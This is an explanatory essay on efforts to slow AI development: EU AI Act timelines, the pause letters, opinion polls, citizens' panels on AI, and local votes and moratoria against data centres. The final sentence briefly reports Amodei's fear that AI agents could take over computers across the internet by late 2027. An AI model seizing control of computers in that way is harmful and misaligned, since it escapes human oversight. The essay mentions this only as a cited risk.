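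None of these duties requires a lab to get the Commission's approval before release or wait a fixed period, whereas the US framework includes a review of up to 30 days. A lab can launch in Europe once its tests and documents are ready. The Act can still delay a launch if that work takes longer than the lab expected, and in 2025 Google and other companies asked for more time to comply with the code.

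Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which it had postponed from July, on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5 two days later, so it missed the two extra years to comply by less than a week. This is slight evidence that OpenAI did not consider the duties a heavy burden, since it would otherwise probably have tried harder to release at least one of the models before the deadline.

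GPT-5 may not have been ready, though, and one company's choice is weak evidence about the others. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Act has since moved the date of a frontier release by a few days or weeks, because a lab that held a model back to finish its paperwork would have little reason to announce the delay.

### What Europeans lost and gained

The Italian ban provides some direct evidence of how losing access affects people's work. Two economists, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared the work of programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Searches for ways around internet blocks rose at the same time. Many people thus soon adapted to the sudden ban, but the study cannot show what effect a delay of several months would have.

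The evidence about growth is weaker. According to PPC Land, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, said in September 2025 that the EU's privacy law had raised European companies' data costs by about 20 per cent compared with American ones. That is a substantial cost for a company that trains models, but it comes from years of complying with a general privacy law, not from launching products late. The chief executives who asked for the clock-stop warned that unclear rules threatened Europe's competitiveness, though they also stood to save money from a delay.

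Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in June 2025 that the debate about postponing the rules was already making companies less willing to engage with them, IAPP reported.

The best evidence for the other side is the changes the companies made. OpenAI and Meta made concessions, and X agreed to permanently stop training the chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts after the Irish regulator took it to court in August 2024. The Cross-Border Data Forum's article says none of the changes at OpenAI and other large AI companies would have happened voluntarily. That slightly overstates the case, because OpenAI had registered its Irish subsidiary six days before the Italian ban and was presumably preparing to deal with European regulators anyway. But OpenAI had offered ChatGPT for four months without the objection form and the age check, and it added both within weeks of losing access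 to Italy.

Four weeks without ChatGPT was a reasonable sacrifice for those changes, since people outside Italy gained the right to object without losing access. Meta AI's eleven-month absence is harder to justify, because the protections covered Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta could have offered the assistant without using those posts.

Nobody can yet make the same comparison for high-risk systems, because companies have not had to pay for full compliance and job applicants have not had the protection. People whose applications go through stand-alone hiring software will not have it until at least December 2027.

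## Open letters, citizens' panels and votes on data centres

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem facing people who want to influence a new technology, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming".

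David Collingridge argued that a technology's harms are hard to predict early on, and that the technology is hard to change by the time they are clear. Calls to slow AI have run into both problems. As Dario Amodei argues, the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about later dangers. By 2026 the models were informative enough, but many businesses were using them and the labs had committed enormous sums to building more. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily reverse and to keep looking for mistakes after making them, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. A limited release follows that advice better than publishing a model's weights, which cannot be recalled once others have copied them.

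The public's power over AI depends heavily on the method it uses. Companies can ignore an open letter. They often pay for citizens' panels, and when they do, they choose the question and decide what to do with the answer. Local voters and councils can make a binding decision to refuse a data centre, but that decision doesn't apply to AI models.

### The pause that nobody took

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with the risks of advanced technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

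No leading lab announced such a pause, and no government imposed one. On 10 May, seven weeks into the proposed six months, Google said it was training Gemini. It later reported that Gemini had beaten GPT-4 on most benchmarks. Elon Musk signed the letter about two weeks after registering his own AI company, xAI, which launched its chatbot Grok that November. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also criticised the letter, and there is no sign that it changed his plans.

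The letter probably helped make AI risk a respectable subject for politicians, and Britain held an international summit on it that November. ChatGPT's popularity might have had the same effect without the letter.

In October 2025 the same institute organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would have no fixed end date and would last until there was both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. The signatories ranged from Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Prince Harry. The statement later passed 100,000 signatures.

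Thirteen months later, the leading labs were still building more capable models. In November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on AI capability that partly resemble the condition about safety, but they included nothing like the condition about public consent.

Signatures matter more when the signers can change a schedule themselves. Amodei, for example, signed the lab employees' letter on pacing, and his company later postponed a training run.

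### What polls say about slowing down

Polls have found much wider support for slowing AI than open letters could show, but the size of the majority depends on how the question is worded. In April 2023, 69 per cent of 20,810 US adults polled by YouGov said they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Soon afterwards Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, worded the question differently in a poll of 2,444 US adults and estimated that 51 per cent supported a pause and 25 per cent opposed it.

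People who aren't told the possible downsides of a pause can easily think it has none. Gallup included a trade-off when it surveyed about 3,100 US adults in spring 2025. It asked them to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. But Gallup didn't tell them how much slower development would be or what people would have to give up.

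The Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll of 2,000 US adults to accompany its 2025 statement. A combined 64 per cent of respondents said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. The institute was campaigning for a ban, but Gallup, which was not, found a similarly lopsided result.

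These majorities have not led to a US law that sets the speed of AI development. Voters who want slower development may care more about prices or immigration, and few candidates made AI a major issue before 2026.

### Panels with no power over release

Poll respondents usually answer within seconds. Organisers of deliberative exercises try to find out what people would think if they had time to learn about a subject and discuss it.

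In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, recruited about 1,000 US adults to help write a "constitution", a set of principles for training a chatbot. The group was chosen to reflect the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on one another's proposals through an online tool called Polis and could add their own. They considered 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

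The organisers kept the statements that had broad support across opinion groups and turned them into instructions for training. About half of the result overlapped with Anthropic's own principles. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. People disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good before individual rights, so the organisers included neither position.

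Anthropic trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on its own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the public's model showed less social bias than the other and was about as good at language and mathematics. In March 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The public therefore changed a commercial product, but participants had no chance to say whether or when Anthropic should release Claude 3. Because Polis collects votes without a structured discussion, the experiment could not show how opinions change when people talk to each other.

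Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs Deliberative Polls, in which a representative sample answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, talks in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. In October 2025 the lab used this method to study the proposals in Colorado's law on automated decisions, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The study also had control groups, according to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. If participants change their minds and people in a control group don't, the discussion is a more likely cause than something in the news.

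That August, two months before the poll, Colorado's legislators had already moved the law's start date from February to June 2026.

AI companies have sponsored Deliberative Polls too. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum that Stanford ran with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants liked agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. During the discussions, they became open to riskier uses if the user kept control, for example by approving actions before the agent completed them. They also preferred that agents ask users about cultural norms rather than guess.

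Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists two guiding questions: how people should use AI agents, and where users see the most value in them. Both presuppose that companies will release agents. Meta accurately calls the exercise "public consultation". Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the results underlined the importance of the company's existing priorities. Stanford announced another forum for 2026 with more companies. None of the six sponsors is known to have delayed or cancelled a product because of the results.

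Some developers had already met the participants' main request. OpenAI's agent Operator, for example, required the user's approval before placing an order. OpenClaw, which first appeared in the same month as the forum, could skip that step if its user allowed it. Its developer didn't sponsor the forum, and the safeguards that 503 people agreed on there didn't restrict what he could put online.

A government can also commission a panel. In 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the Council of the EU, brought together 60 residents chosen by lot to discuss Europe's approach to AI over three weekends between February and April. They broadly wanted Europe to benefit from AI while people stayed in control of it. Negotiators had agreed on the text of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024. The panel therefore met too late to influence the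 dates in the Act, though it could still advise on later policy.

In all these exercises, somebody else kept the decision about whether and when to release an AI system or start enforcing a law.

### Towns that can refuse

A new data centre needs land, electricity and usually permits from local or state authorities. Officials and voters can withhold these, and increasingly do. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* reports that developers cancelled at least 25 US projects in 2025 after local opposition, up from six in 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later.

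Data Center Watch, a project that tracks political risks to data centres, reported in *Q1 2026* that by the end of March 2026 legislators in 14 states had proposed statewide moratoria, and Maine had come within one House vote of adopting one. On 14 July New York became the first state to impose one. Its legislature had passed a bill for a one-year moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul decided to act on her own (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). Her executive order pauses state environmental permits for the largest data centres for up to a year while officials write rules to protect residents and the environment, according to her announcement, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers* (WebWire). Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) put the value of the affected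 projects at $10 billion.

In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott changed his position within a year. In November 2025 he wanted the state to become an "epicenter of AI development". On 3 August 2026, while running for re-election, he stopped new data centres from connecting to the grid until the state had audited them. On 21 September he also paused approval of their environmental permits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). For the audit, the state asked developers about their electricity and water use, owners and tax breaks. The audit covered up to 300 projects, mostly data centres (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). Many other projects fell outside the August order (KERA News, 2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*).

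Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had called for a moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). About two weeks later, regulators started reviewing environmental permits again (Scripps News, 2026, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). The pause had lasted about eight weeks, which is inconvenient for a developer that needs more than a year to build but rarely ends a project.

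Voters in other states made more lasting decisions on the same day. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 local measures in ten states to restrict data centres. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Elsewhere, voters banned construction or stopped all planned facilities. Across the measures, 77 per cent of voters rejected data centre development. Citizens themselves had initiated more than half of the measures.

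Most of these voters were probably not trying to slow AI. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists their concerns as electricity costs, local control and the rapid growth of AI infrastructure. Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he asked about their problems. A company that paid for its own power plant and recycled its water might win over some of these voters without changing its models. Data centres also run streaming services and ordinary websites, so a ban affects much more than AI.

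### How much computing opponents have stopped

The available counts measure different things. Data Center Watch includes projects that are only delayed, while the news company Heatmap counts cancellations after sustained local opposition, based on a survey of officials, regulatory filings and local media (*Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026*, 2026). The climate consultancy Relae found that opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

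| Source | Period | What happened | US projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 2025 | Cancelled | At least 25 | At least 4.7 gigawatts |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July to September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap | July to September 2026 | Cancelled | Not stated | About $130 billion |
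| Heatmap | January to September 2026 | Cancelled | Not stated | At least $260 billion |

Heatmap's third-quarter figure is twice Relae's, so neither is precise. Heatmap thinks its total is too low because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned investment.

The $260 billion is hard to compare with the more than $800 billion that the largest US technology companies expected to spend on data centres and AI in 2026, because a cancelled project's budget would have covered several years of work. Opponents have therefore not stopped a third of this spending, even though the first figure is nearly a third of the second.

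Electrical capacity gives a better comparison. Developers around the world planned to complete 140 projects in 2026, with a total capacity of 16 gigawatts, according to the research firm Sightline Climate, cited in *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026). Latitude Media reported that only 5 gigawatts of this was under construction in February. The 4.7 gigawatts that US developers cancelled in 2025 is 29 per cent of the capacity planned worldwide for 2026 and almost as much as was under construction in February.

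The effect is smaller than those percentages, because the cancelled projects would have opened over several years and some would have failed anyway. BloombergNEF, another research firm, expects US data centres to need 106 gigawatts by 2035, and the 4.7 gigawatts cancelled in 2025 is 4 per cent of that. The effect of those cancellations on computing capacity is probably closer to 4 per cent than to 29, though the much larger cancellations of 2026 will add to it.

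Many projects are also late for reasons other than local opposition. Sightline expected a combination of power constraints, equipment shortages and opposition to delay 30 to 50 per cent of the 2026 projects. In 2025, before the largest protests, 26 per cent of 110 projects were late.

A refusal also takes a long time to affect a lab. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, so a project refused in September 2026 would probably not have opened before the autumn of 2027. If a lab then had 10 per cent less computing power for research than planned, its research would be only about 5 per cent slower under the assumptions of Gan's race model. A lab could also protect its research by turning away customers, so local refusals may eventually slow adoption more than research. No lab is known to have changed a release date because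 a town refused a data centre.

### Is deliberation too slow?

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, often cited as an example to follow, began discussing abortion in November 2016 and voted for change in April 2017. The referendum followed in May 2018. AI labs now release models only weeks apart, so by the end of an eighteen-month process to consider one model, few people would still be using it. The Collective Intelligence Project makes a similar point in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, noting that companies are in effect making the decisions about agents by already deploying them while the debate continues.

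But parliamentary work and a national vote took up much of the Irish timetable. Belgium's panel needed three weekends, and the Stanford forum on agents met within a single month. Choosing participants and preparing balanced material takes longer, but a government could keep a panel ready. Amodei has argued that pacing would give society more time to deliberate, and the 60-to-90-day wait in his proposed law would be long enough for three weekends of discussion.

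A citizens' panel could decide which risks justify delaying a model, how long a delay should last and who may end it, and leave regulators to apply those rules to each release. Citizens are better placed to answer these questions than to assess benchmark scores. They would still have to revise the rules as models changed, but not every few weeks.

### Can a panel change a decision already made?

Companies can use a panel to make their plans look democratic. Meta launched its AI assistant in the United States in September 2023 and held a public forum on generative AI the following month. The forum had 1,545 participants, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, and was much larger than the one on agents. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reported the results in April 2024, the month in which Meta extended the assistant to more than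 a dozen other countries. Participants were therefore discussing how a product should behave when Meta had already released it.

The researchers Malkin and Alnemr studied deliberative projects run by large technology companies. According to a summary by The Living Library, they look at who commissioned each project, what it was allowed to consider and what came of it. By those standards the forum on agents looks weak, because six companies helped shape it, the questions did not cover release, and the sponsors promised no particular action.

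Such panels can still be useful. The disability principle in Claude 3 came from the public, and when a company publishes a panel's findings, critics can quote them if the company ignores them. Independent organisations also checked Stanford's briefing material for balance, which makes it harder for a sponsor to steer the discussion. The more serious weakness is timing. A panel could influence a release if it met before the company set a date and the company had promised to publish a reply to each recommendation. No frontier lab is known to have accepted those conditions for a release.

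### Do blocked data centres move elsewhere?

Rejected data centres sometimes go ahead at or near the original site. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected Project Blue, a large data centre whose site had to become part of the city to use its water. The developer then continued with the project outside the city limits and switched to a cooling system that needs much less water. Residents won a concession on water but only delayed construction.

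Developers are finding it harder to move data centre projects to other sites within the United States. Data Center Watch (2026) reports in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that opposition groups are active in 49 states and that some authorities now restrict data centres before anyone has proposed one. Even Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, voted in September 2026 to pause new applications, according to a headline carried by DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. A developer that has to look for a second or third site loses months each time, even if it eventually finds one.

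Companies can still build data centres abroad, where residents may have less say. After the November elections, some leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium. This would stop companies from making American towns compete for data centres, but it would give them a stronger reason to build abroad, and preventing that would take an international agreement.

Two international appeals in November 2026 dealt with AI risk, but neither would limit the speed of development. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks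 teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Governments could in principle include a speed limit in it, though he did not ask for one. If they take the full year, they will agree in November 2027, after the date by which Amodei fears AI agents could take over computers across the internet.
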